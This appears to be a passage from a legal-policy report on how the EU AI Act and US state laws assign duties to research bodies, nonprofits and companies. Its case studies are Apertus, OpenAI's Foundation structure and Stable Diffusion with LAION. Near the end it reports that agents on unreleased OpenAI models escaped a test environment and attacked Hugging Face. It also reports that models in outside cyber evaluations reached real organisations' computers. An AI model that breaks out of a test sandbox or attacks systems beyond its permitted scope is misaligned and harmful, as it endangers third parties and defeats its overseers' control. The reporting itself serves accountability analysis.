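A fixed fraction is easy to apply, but it also encourages firms to stay just below it. Yew and colleagues expect firms to limit their technical changes to avoid a provider's duties, for example by steering a model with written instructions instead of retraining it. A change that uses little computing can also be harmful, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

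### Open-source models

The Act also exempts developers who release their work openly from some duties, which matters to research bodies because many of them do so. Under Article 53(2), the provider of a general-purpose model need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for firms that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The provider must still produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Article 2(12) gives open-source systems a broader exemption, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the Act's special transparency rules, such as those for chatbots.

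A licence that limits a model to scientific use helps to show a scientific purpose, and Wernick and Meding suggest it as a possible way for academics to limit their liability. But the Commission's guidelines do not accept a research-only licence as open-source, so the researcher could not fall back on the lighter duties for open-source models if the research exclusion did not apply. The guidelines do allow open-source licences to include reasonable restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

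Companies can also misuse openness. Yew and colleagues discuss "open-washing", in which a firm claims the benefits of open source while withholding documentation or attaching restrictive terms. They also mention firms that release free models to undercut competitors.

A research arm could give a company a more direct advantage. The company might fund a nonprofit to train and openly release a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the systemic-risk line, and then build a commercial product on it. The nonprofit would have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary. If the company did not commission the model and made only slight changes to it, it would have no duties as a provider of the model, though it would still be responsible for any high-risk system it built. Other firms could use the model on the same terms, and the exemption exists to encourage that kind of sharing,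 though the arrangement may look like avoidance.

### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

The language model Apertus is a good test of these rules because public institutions built it at close to the largest scale that still qualifies for the open-source exemption. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

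They put the computing for the larger model at 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The usual rough formula gives nearly the same answer:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Operations | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (estimated from the formula) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7 times | 7 percent |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | 67 times | 67 percent |

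Both Apertus models are well above the threshold for a general-purpose model and below the one for systemic risk. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The developers would find it hard to invoke the research exclusion in Article 2(6), because they offer Apertus for a broad range of uses and not only for science. They might have argued that free releases by public universities are not commercial, but they chose instead to design the model to meet the Act's data rules.

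It is less clear which institution is the provider. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list ten affiliations, including Vischer, a Swiss law firm, and a research institute in Austria. Under the guidelines, the provider would usually be the coordinator. The three leads named in the report work at EPFL and ETH Zurich, so either university, or both together, could be the provider.

As open-source providers below 10^25 operations, the developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but they do not need to appoint a representative in the EU. They went further by excluding websites whose owners had used a robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away, and they applied the preferences owners had expressed by January 2025 to older copies of their pages. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information, and used a training method that discourages a model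 from memorising passages word for word. In the developers' tests, the model did not reproduce text verbatim even when it had been trained on that text 128 times.

The team published the weights, training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check much of this work. The model's page on Hugging Face also links to a public summary of the training data and a document on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the models can still produce false or toxic answers and advise users to test them further before deployment.

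Apertus shows that a public research body can comply with the Act, but the project had around a hundred contributors, a national supercomputer and legal advisers. A lab of eight doctoral students that used more than 10^23 operations to train a model would have far less support. If it released the model under an open licence, however, only two duties would remain, and they would be much lighter than a commercial provider's.

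The 70-billion-parameter model's margin below 10^25 operations is shrinking. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million more GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of training for it. The developers estimate that the original training of both models used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the power draw they assume, the additional hours come to about 0.84 gigawatt-hours, or 17 percent of the original amount. If computing rose in the same proportion, the model's total is now roughly 8 × 10^24 operations.

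This estimate leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, but Recital 111 counts it. According to *Apertus 1.5*, the whole project received 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 gigawatt-hours, including experiments that probably do not count. If about half of that had gone into steps that do count, the total would have passed 10^25. The universities would then have to notify the Commission, and they would lose the open-source exemption unless they could show that the model did not pose a systemic risk.

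### The Omnibus, guidance and enforcement

In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. Wernick and Meding report that in the proposal the Commission recognised a need for guidelines on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice, chiefly because of medical research.

The final Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery. The delay gives universities more time to prepare any high-risk systems they develop. The delay does not change who counts as a provider or what counts as research, and it does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

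The promised guidance on research seems not to have appeared by mid-2026, since Wernick and Meding were still asking for it in the ICML 2026 version of their paper. Meszaros and colleagues add that EU law has no single definition of scientific research, so the Commission would have to write one or explain how to do without one.

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Wernick and Meding think the Commission is unlikely to prioritise research organisations. But they expect university legal departments to advise against publishing models in doubtful cases, because there are no court decisions to reassure them.

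## OpenAI, a nonprofit that controls a company

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit controls the company that trains and sells the models. The nonprofit chooses the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop a release. This is the reverse of the usual worry about research arms, which is that a company will pay a nonprofit or a university to build its models.

### Three structures in ten years

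OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The charity and the laboratory were then the same legal entity.

In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary's investors could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything above that. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former employee and lawyers from advocacy groups, describes the nonprofit's control in this period as "management-level". The nonprofit had also kept the right to govern AGI, so Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

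In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to transfer its whole business to a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have run projects in areas such as health care and education, with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were already reviewing OpenAI's plans, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

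The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the company is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company when the change took effect, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. A warrant has replaced the cap on investors' profits. It gives the Foundation the right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

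These percentages have probably changed. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026, which would make a 26 percent stake worth about $222 billion. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report from December, gives the lower figure in its title. Either the company has issued shares that reduced the Foundation's percentage, or the Foundation valued its stake at an earlier price.

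### The attorneys general's conditions

Both attorneys general used their authority over charities rather than an AI law. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, and Delaware had no equivalent. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Each agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments.

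California's terms are in a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, issue stock that can vote on directors. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On other matters, they may weigh both. Not For Private Gain argues that the stricter rule should also cover matters such as lobbying.

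The wording of the mission matters less than who can enforce it, because similar missions are common in the industry. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes comparable promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At OpenAI, two state officials can go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglect its mission.

They also receive information. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but the memorandum gives him no veto. To block the proposal, he would have to persuade a court that it breached the memorandum or charity law.

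These duties bind only OpenAI, because it began as a charity and needed two officials not to object when it reorganised. A competitor that had always been an ordinary company would not have had to negotiate such duties.

### What the safety committee can stop

The most important condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it must remain a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors.

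The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. Under the California memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

SB 53 gives no one the power to hold back a model, though the state can seek a fine from a large frontier developer that ignores its own framework. On paper, the charity conditions are therefore stricter than the AI statute on whether a model is released, the decision that matters most to the public.

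The committee's power is less clear before release. It oversees "development" as well as deployment, and it could perhaps order a pause in training as a safety measure. But the conditions describe a halt to release as the most it can require. A September 2024 board document describes the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain asked for it. The conditions also do not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has refused or delayed a release.

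### Which of them are affiliates

OpenAI illustrates why the state AI laws define affiliates by control instead of share ownership. OpenAI Group's largest shareholder held only about 27 percent, so the company would have no parent under a 50 percent ownership test like the one in California's campaign-finance rules. But the Foundation controls the company in the ordinary legal sense, because it can appoint every director and remove any of them. It also controls the company's subsidiaries, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the operating company.

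| Body | Share of OpenAI Group, October 2025 | Power over its directors | Affiliate of the operating company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent | Appoints all of them and can remove any | Yes |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, as a parent |
| Microsoft | About 27 percent | Can vote to remove directors but cannot appoint them | Probably not |

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but both the Foundation and shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's powers to appoint and remove directors as exclusive.

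Microsoft cannot use that vote alone. On the October 2025 figures, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74 percent, so they would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined stock to remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep. Without Microsoft they would have had only 47 percent, so Microsoft could in effect have blocked such a removal, though that power falls far short of directing the company. Even if a vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

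Microsoft might still control OpenAI through a contract. A large supplier or licensee can pressure a company by threatening to leave, but such pressure does not normally count as the power to direct management. A contract that let Microsoft veto OpenAI's budget or training plans would be stronger evidence of control.

Whether Microsoft is OpenAI's affiliate hardly matters under SB 53, because OpenAI's own revenue is well above $500 million, but affiliate status would matter for a smaller lab. If a lab with $100 million in revenue sold 27 percent of its shares to a large technology company that could not appoint directors, the investor's revenue would probably not count, and the lab would remain in the lighter tier. Affiliate status could also matter to Microsoft under the federal FRONTIER Act bill, whose emergency orders would bind a developer's affiliates.

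The bill's definition covers control only "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would make the Foundation an affiliate of the operating company, because OpenAI Group stands between them, but oddly not of OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls directly.

The affiliate rule would matter most if the Foundation began to train models itself. It is well placed to do so because the company must give it reasonable access to research, models and staff without charge. SB 53 would then count the company's revenue toward the Foundation's, which would put the Foundation in the tier with heavier duties even if it never sold anything. The rule works well here because the link between the Foundation and the company is formal and easy to prove.

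### The company that answers to the AI laws

The Foundation currently appears to have no duties under SB 53. It controls a frontier developer, but choosing directors or approving a release is not training a model or initiating its training. New York and Illinois might be able to treat the whole group as one person "acting in concert".

OpenAI (2026) published its safety framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with the Act. It does not explicitly say that OpCo trains the models, but SB 53 places the duty on the developer, so OpenAI evidently regards OpCo as the developer. OpCo would also have to pay any fine for breaking the Act.

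The framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the EU provider of OpenAI's most capable models. The Irish company need not have trained the models itself, because a company that has a model developed for it can also be the provider. A corporate group can therefore have one company answer to California and another to the European Commission for the same model.

The framework mentions the Foundation only near the end. OpenAI must show the Foundation's safety committee and the Irish company's board any material changes "for oversight", but the company's legal department manages the process. The framework does not expressly require the committee to approve changes, although the contract with the Foundation may.

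In February 2026, soon after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group claimed that the company had broken SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. If such a claim succeeded, OpCo would be liable under the Act, but the committee that could have stopped the release would not. Anyone who thought the committee had been careless would have to ask an attorney general to act under charity law.

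### A safeguard or a formality

OpenAI's supporters treat nonprofit control as a safeguard that other developers lack. OpenAI called the new structure the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) welcomed it for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company free to compete. OpenAI is an interested party, and Coons represents Delaware, which earns money and prestige from companies that incorporate there. Not For Private Gain's view is more persuasive because the group had campaigned against the restructuring. It still considered the result contrary to the charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal, mainly because of the committee's approval rights.

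Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, takes the opposite view. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But Altman returned within days, after staff and investors revolted, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode suggests that a nonprofit can have full legal control of a company and still be unable to use it against the company's staff and investors.

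The overlap between the two boards is the sceptics' best argument. In October 2025 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, but most of them would have been its own directors too. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution, because it pays out only if the company grows enormously.

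The boards overlapped almost as much a year later. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Two finance executives who became directors in July sat on both. The *Report Card* also cites court evidence that Altman and another director held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. These stakes don't prove that either director decided badly, but they weaken the claim that the directors will put the mission first when it conflicts with the company's growth.

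The second director who serves only the Foundation is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board and its safety committee in September 2026. His appointment is the best recent evidence for the favourable view. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A board that wanted a safety committee only for show would probably not have chosen someone with these views. However, the conditions required a second such director by late October, and Christiano thinks outsiders should judge developers by results they can verify.

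The results in 2026 were poor. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee could not have prevented this by halting a release, because the models were unreleased, but its duty to oversee development practices covered the testing. In October, three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is only their side of the dispute, but the committee depends on staff like them to learn what is going wrong.

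### Enforcement and a possible public offering

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he named both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major laboratory faced the same problem. No court has yet tested the allegations.

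The suit shows how a state can bring claims against a nonprofit parent that an AI statute doesn't cover, since neither of those claims depends on who trained the model. It also suggests that the state did not learn enough from the memorandum's regular meetings. Bonta had to serve a subpoena for details of the incidents, and according to the complaint, OpenAI supplied mostly public material. PPC Land reported that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, likewise named the Foundation, OpenAI Group and OpCo as separate defendants. The Federal Trade Commission, which has limited power over nonprofits, sent OpenAI formal demands for documents in October.

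A public offering would make the Foundation's control less secure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company could be ready in 2027, according to Perez, in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. Selling shares to the public would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the stock, making a two-thirds vote against one of its chosen directors easier to win. If its stake fell to 15 percent, the other shareholders would need about 78 percent of their combined stock to win such a vote, compared with 90 percent in October 2025. The sale would not by itself remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which depends on its Class N shares and not on its percentage.

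New investors might also press the Foundation to give up its special shares, and its board may do so after notifying California. A coalition of advocacy groups has asked Bonta to examine the Foundation's independence and to commission an outside valuation of its assets before any offering, according to the Economic Security Project. Elon Musk, a co-founder, asked a federal court to undo the conversion to a for-profit business. The judge dismissed his case in May 2026 because the jury found he had sued too late.

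## Stable Diffusion and LAION, built by a university lab and a nonprofit with company money

Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, was released in August 2022 by people working for organisations with no common owner. Robin Rombach, a researcher at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser, of the startup Runway, led its design and training. Stability AI, a London company, supplied the computers, and LAION, a German nonprofit, supplied the data set of images. The work, the money and the model were spread among these partners, unlike at OpenAI, where one group holds the models and one board can stop a release. The partners soon quarrelled over a new version, and a photographer took LAION to court.

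### Who did what

Rombach, Esser and three colleagues described the method behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, a 2022 conference paper from CompVis, a university group that had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time, and can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Doing this for every pixel takes a lot of computation, so the researchers compress each picture to an eighth of its height and width. The model then works on a 64-by-64 grid instead of 512 by 512 pixels. A separate network turns the user's words into numbers that steer the result.

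Training Stable Diffusion was cheap by industry standards but not for a university department. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by Rombach and Esser, lists 150,000 chip-hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 24 days. At $4 per chip-hour, roughly what cloud companies charged at the time, that is $600,000. On its software page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion*, the lab thanks Stability AI for a "generous compute donation".

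Stability AI described a larger role for itself. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Esser and Rombach with leading the work, but also mentions the company's "own generative AI team" and presents the model as the first in a series trained on the company's cluster of 4,000 chips. In a statement to Congress, Stability AI (2023) said that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model. The accounts agree on who led the work but differ on whether the company made a gift or ran a project. Under the US state laws, that difference could decide whether the company "initiated" the training.

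LAION supplied the data. Its founders held their first meeting in July 2021, and by the following year it had published LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a short description. According to LG Hamburg (2024), the regional court that heard the photographer's case, LAION took links and descriptions from an existing American collection, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It dropped the poor matches and kept the links and descriptions of the rest. The published data set contains no images, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download them again.

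Rombach and Esser trained on English-language parts of this collection. For the later stages they kept only images that a program had scored as attractive and probably free of watermarks. According to Stability AI, the scoring program drew on ratings by Stable Diffusion's early testers, so the model's users had helped select its training data.

The photographer's lawyers pointed to an interview in which a company's founder claimed to have financed LAION's data set. The court removed the company's name from the published judgment, but *German Court finds LAION's copying of images non-infringing* (Brüß, 2024) identifies it as Stability AI. LAION replied that the company, like another organisation, had given it computing time in its early days, but no money and no special access.

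The partners' statements about the model's purpose were also inconsistent. The model card describes it as intended "for research purposes only" and unfit for products without further safety measures, partly because the training data included adult material. Yet Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a licence that allowed commercial use. A regulator applying a purpose exemption, such as the EU's exclusion for models made solely for science, could not have relied on the research-only label alone.

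### The quarrel over version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face employee julien-c made the request public in *Report: Legal issue(s)* and wrote that Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had.

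Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that the new version continued the published research, that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, and that Runway had not violated anyone's rights. He also thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers soon withdrew the request. Stability AI's position was weak if the earlier versions were under the open licence, because that licence lets anyone modify and distribute the model.

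Users in the thread argued about why Stability AI had not released the version itself. Some linked the delay to Anna Eshoo, a California congresswoman who had asked the White House to act on image models released without safeguards. Others suspected that the company wanted to control a product that had become valuable. None had inside knowledge. Whatever the reason, Stability AI had paid for the computing but could not hold the model back, because a partner already had a copy and believed it had the right to publish it. A regulator with the power to delay releases would have the same problem unless the law also bound every partner with a copy.

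### Andy Baio's charge of data laundering

In September 2022, the American technologist and blogger Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "a kind of data laundering". His article *AI Data Laundering* described a pipeline in which academics and nonprofits gather huge amounts of material, build something from it and release it under an open licence, and companies then use the result commercially. In a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *AI data laundering*, he argued that companies leave data collection and training to noncommercial bodies to avoid accountability and possible legal liability. Baio accepted that nobody yet knew whether training on copyrighted works was unlawful, but thought a claim would be harder to win if the collecting and training had been noncommercial.

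His charge does not require bad faith, since each participant can truthfully say that someone else did the part to which an outsider objects.

LAION answered most fully in court, where it argued that it was made up of unpaid researchers, so it was unsurprising that some earned their living at technology companies. It published its data sets and models free of charge and showed how it had built them, so other scientists could check and repeat the work. Its paper on the data set had 1,403 citations by April 2024. LAION also argued that companies' use of the data had no bearing on whether its own work was research.

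Other researchers valued open releases for similar reasons. In Stability AI's launch announcement, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, welcomed the project for giving scientists access to this kind of technology. According to the model card, for example, the model memorised some images that appeared repeatedly in the training data, and readers can look for them with a search tool. Outsiders cannot do that when a developer keeps its data secret. This is a strong argument for publishing the data, but it does not settle who should be responsible for harm that the data or the model causes.

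### The case in the Hamburg courts

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found that LAION had downloaded one of his pictures while building its data set. The copy was a watermarked preview from the website of the stock agency that sold his work. He sued to stop LAION from copying the photograph to create AI training data. The case concerned only that download, and neither Stability AI nor Runway was a defendant.

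German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns. Both come from the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The general exception, section 44b of the German Copyright Act, is open to anyone, including companies, but copyright owners can opt out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The research exception, section 60d, covers research organisations and similar bodies, and owners cannot opt out of it.

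| Exception | Regional court, September 2024 | Appeal court, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General data mining, section 44b | Left open, because the agency's opt-out was probably valid | Applies, because the opt-out was not machine-readable |
| Research, section 60d | Applies | Applies |

The regional court dismissed the claim under the research exception alone. It rejected the defence for temporary copies because LAION had downloaded the pictures deliberately to analyse them. On the general exception, it leaned towards the photographer. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content. Although the terms were in ordinary English, the judges thought that software able to match pictures with descriptions could probably understand them.

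Kneschke objected that collecting links is not research and that LAION's statutes mentioned only promoting research. The court replied that research includes the preparatory steps that make later findings possible, and that LAION had made the data available to scientists. It judged noncommercial status by the activity, not by how the organisation was run or funded. Publishing the data set free of charge was enough to make the activity noncommercial, even though companies might train products on it and some LAION members worked at such companies.

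Critics thought the court had been too generous. The IPKat's *The German LAION decision* (2024) considers the court's understanding of the data-mining exceptions problematic, particularly the step from mining data to training AI. But the court did not rule on training. It distinguished between creating a data set, training a model and using the model to make new pictures, and decided only whether LAION could lawfully copy for the first.

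The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, upheld the result on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both the general exception and the research exception. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges held that software in 2021 could not yet identify and act on an opt-out written in ordinary language. They classed making the data set as applied research. Companies could use it too, but this did not change the result, because anything published openly is open to companies.

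The appeal court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Kneschke confirmed that he was appealing (Preiss, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*, 2025), and the Federal Court set a hearing for 3 September 2026 (CEPIC, *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case*, 2026).

These rulings support Baio in one respect. The courts judged LAION's copying separately, so the later commercial use did not affect whether that copying was legal, and this is the separation he complained about. But the separation also works against companies. The data set holds only links, so anyone who trains a model on it has to copy the pictures again and needs their own legal basis for doing so. *AI and Copyright* (2025), by another law firm, Grünecker, stresses that the appeal ruling covers making data sets, not training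 models on them.

Under the appeal court's reasoning, a company that downloaded the same photograph in 2021 for the same purpose could also have used the general exception, so LAION gained no advantage here from being a nonprofit research body. It would have an advantage where an owner has validly opted out, because a research organisation may still copy those works and a company may not. Owners have more reason to opt out properly now than they had in 2021.

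### The clause on decisive influence

The EU directive defines a research organisation as one whose main goal is scientific research and which operates on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests all its profits, or has a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. To prevent companies from using research organisations as fronts, it also requires that a company with a decisive influence over the organisation cannot get preferential access to the results. The German version, in section 60d, denies the exception to an organisation that works with a private company if the company has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

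The same company has to meet both conditions. For example, a nonprofit would lose the research exception if a software firm appointed most of its board and received each data set three months before the public. It would keep the exception if the firm appointed the board but received the data at the same time as everyone else, or if the firm received the data early but had no power over the nonprofit. The directive's recitals approve of partnerships between research bodies and companies, so a nonprofit does not lose the exception just by accepting a company's money or sharing its equipment.

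Kneschke had evidence about two companies, and each seemed to meet at most one of the conditions:

- The company that had allegedly financed the data set employed a co-founder of LAION as its head of machine learning operations and another member as a research scientist. The regional court held that two employees did not prove a decisive influence. Kneschke had not claimed that the company got the data early, only that it had trained its service on them.
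- An employee of a different company was said to have contributed $5,000. In a chat from September 2021, a LAION co-founder allegedly offered to hand over an earlier, smaller data set before the public could have it. The court did not decide whether such an offer amounted to preferential access, because nothing suggested that this company had a decisive influence over LAION.

The appeal court also found no decisive influence by a private company. Both rulings fit the wording of the German clause, but they show how hard the clause is for an outsider to use. The regional court put the burden of proof on the photographer, who had job titles, an interview and a chat log, but not the agreements under which LAION received its computing time. A safety regulator with power to demand documents would be better placed to prove such influence.

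The directive may be stricter than the German text. It makes the absence of preferential access part of the definition of a research organisation, so arguably the organisation has to prove it. It also excludes an organisation if the influential company *can* enjoy preferential access, whereas the German clause applies only if the company has it. A nonprofit with a company-appointed board and no rule against early access might therefore fail the EU test before it had shared any data. Neither difference would have helped Kneschke much, because he failed to show influence.

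The clause would work less well in a safety law without changes. In copyright, it makes sense to excuse an organisation that shares its results with everyone, because the public gains the knowledge in return. A dangerous model is more dangerous when everyone has it, so open release is a poor reason to lift a safety duty. The clause also only withdraws the research body's exemption. It does not move any duty to the company, which in copyright is already liable for its own copying. If New York added the same clause to its exemption for universities, the law would apply to a university that a company dominated, but the company would still have no duties unless it had initiated the training.

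### Who would be the developer under a safety law

Copyright law lets the owner of a work object to copying, but it does not require anyone to test a model, secure it, or report an accident. The Hamburg courts decided that LAION could download Kneschke's photograph. They did not rule on the safety of LAION's data set or Stable Diffusion, and a ruling for Kneschke would not have made either safer.

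Stable Diffusion was in any case far too small for the US laws. An A100 chip can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 of the relevant operations per second, so 150,000 chip-hours give an upper limit of

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.1 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

That is about one six-hundredth of 10^26 and slightly above the EU's line of 10^23 for general-purpose models. But chips run well below their maximum speed in real training. The model would have reached the EU line only if its chips had averaged about 60 percent of that speed.

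If the same partners had trained a model large enough for the US state laws, the test of who "trained, or initiated the training of" it would have given these answers:

| Participant | Contribution | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| LMU Munich | Rombach's research and training work | Probably, because he did the work as its researcher |
| Runway | Esser's research and training work, and version 1.5 | Probably, for the same reason |
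| Stability AI | Computers, some staff, the launch | Only if a court finds that it initiated the training |
| LAION | Links to the images and their descriptions | No |

Two organizations would most likely count as developers, and neither paid for the computing. Stability AI's position would depend on which account of 2022 a court believed. Its own publicity would be evidence against it, because a company that describes the model as the first of its own series, trained on its own machines, looks more like a client that ordered the work than a donor. In Illinois or New York, a regulator could also argue that the partners had acted in concert and were together one person.

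New York's abandoned transfer clause would not have applied, because a developer that grants an open licence does not give up all its rights. The EU's test covers a body that develops a model or has one developed, but it depends on whose name is on the release, which is unclear here. The weights of the early versions appeared under the CompVis name, Stability AI announced the launch, and Runway published version 1.5 under its own name. Under the EU's test, versions 1.4 and 1.5 could therefore have had different providers, although the same two people developed the original model.

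None of these tests would cover LAION, because it supplied only data. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse, which they could find because LAION had published the data set. LAION withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year. No AI safety law required either step, and the laws since passed in California, New York and Illinois would not require them now.

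## Outside testing firms in the security incidents of 2026

Companies also hire outside firms to test models, usually before release. Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had entered other organisations' computer systems during such a test. All four had used the same tester, the Israeli security company Irregular. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a separate incident.

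In these tests, a model must break into a made-up company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them, so the exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers.

### What each developer disclosed

Anthropic's case, the first to become public, involved a contractor. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular provided the test environment and Anthropic wrote the instructions. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two firms.

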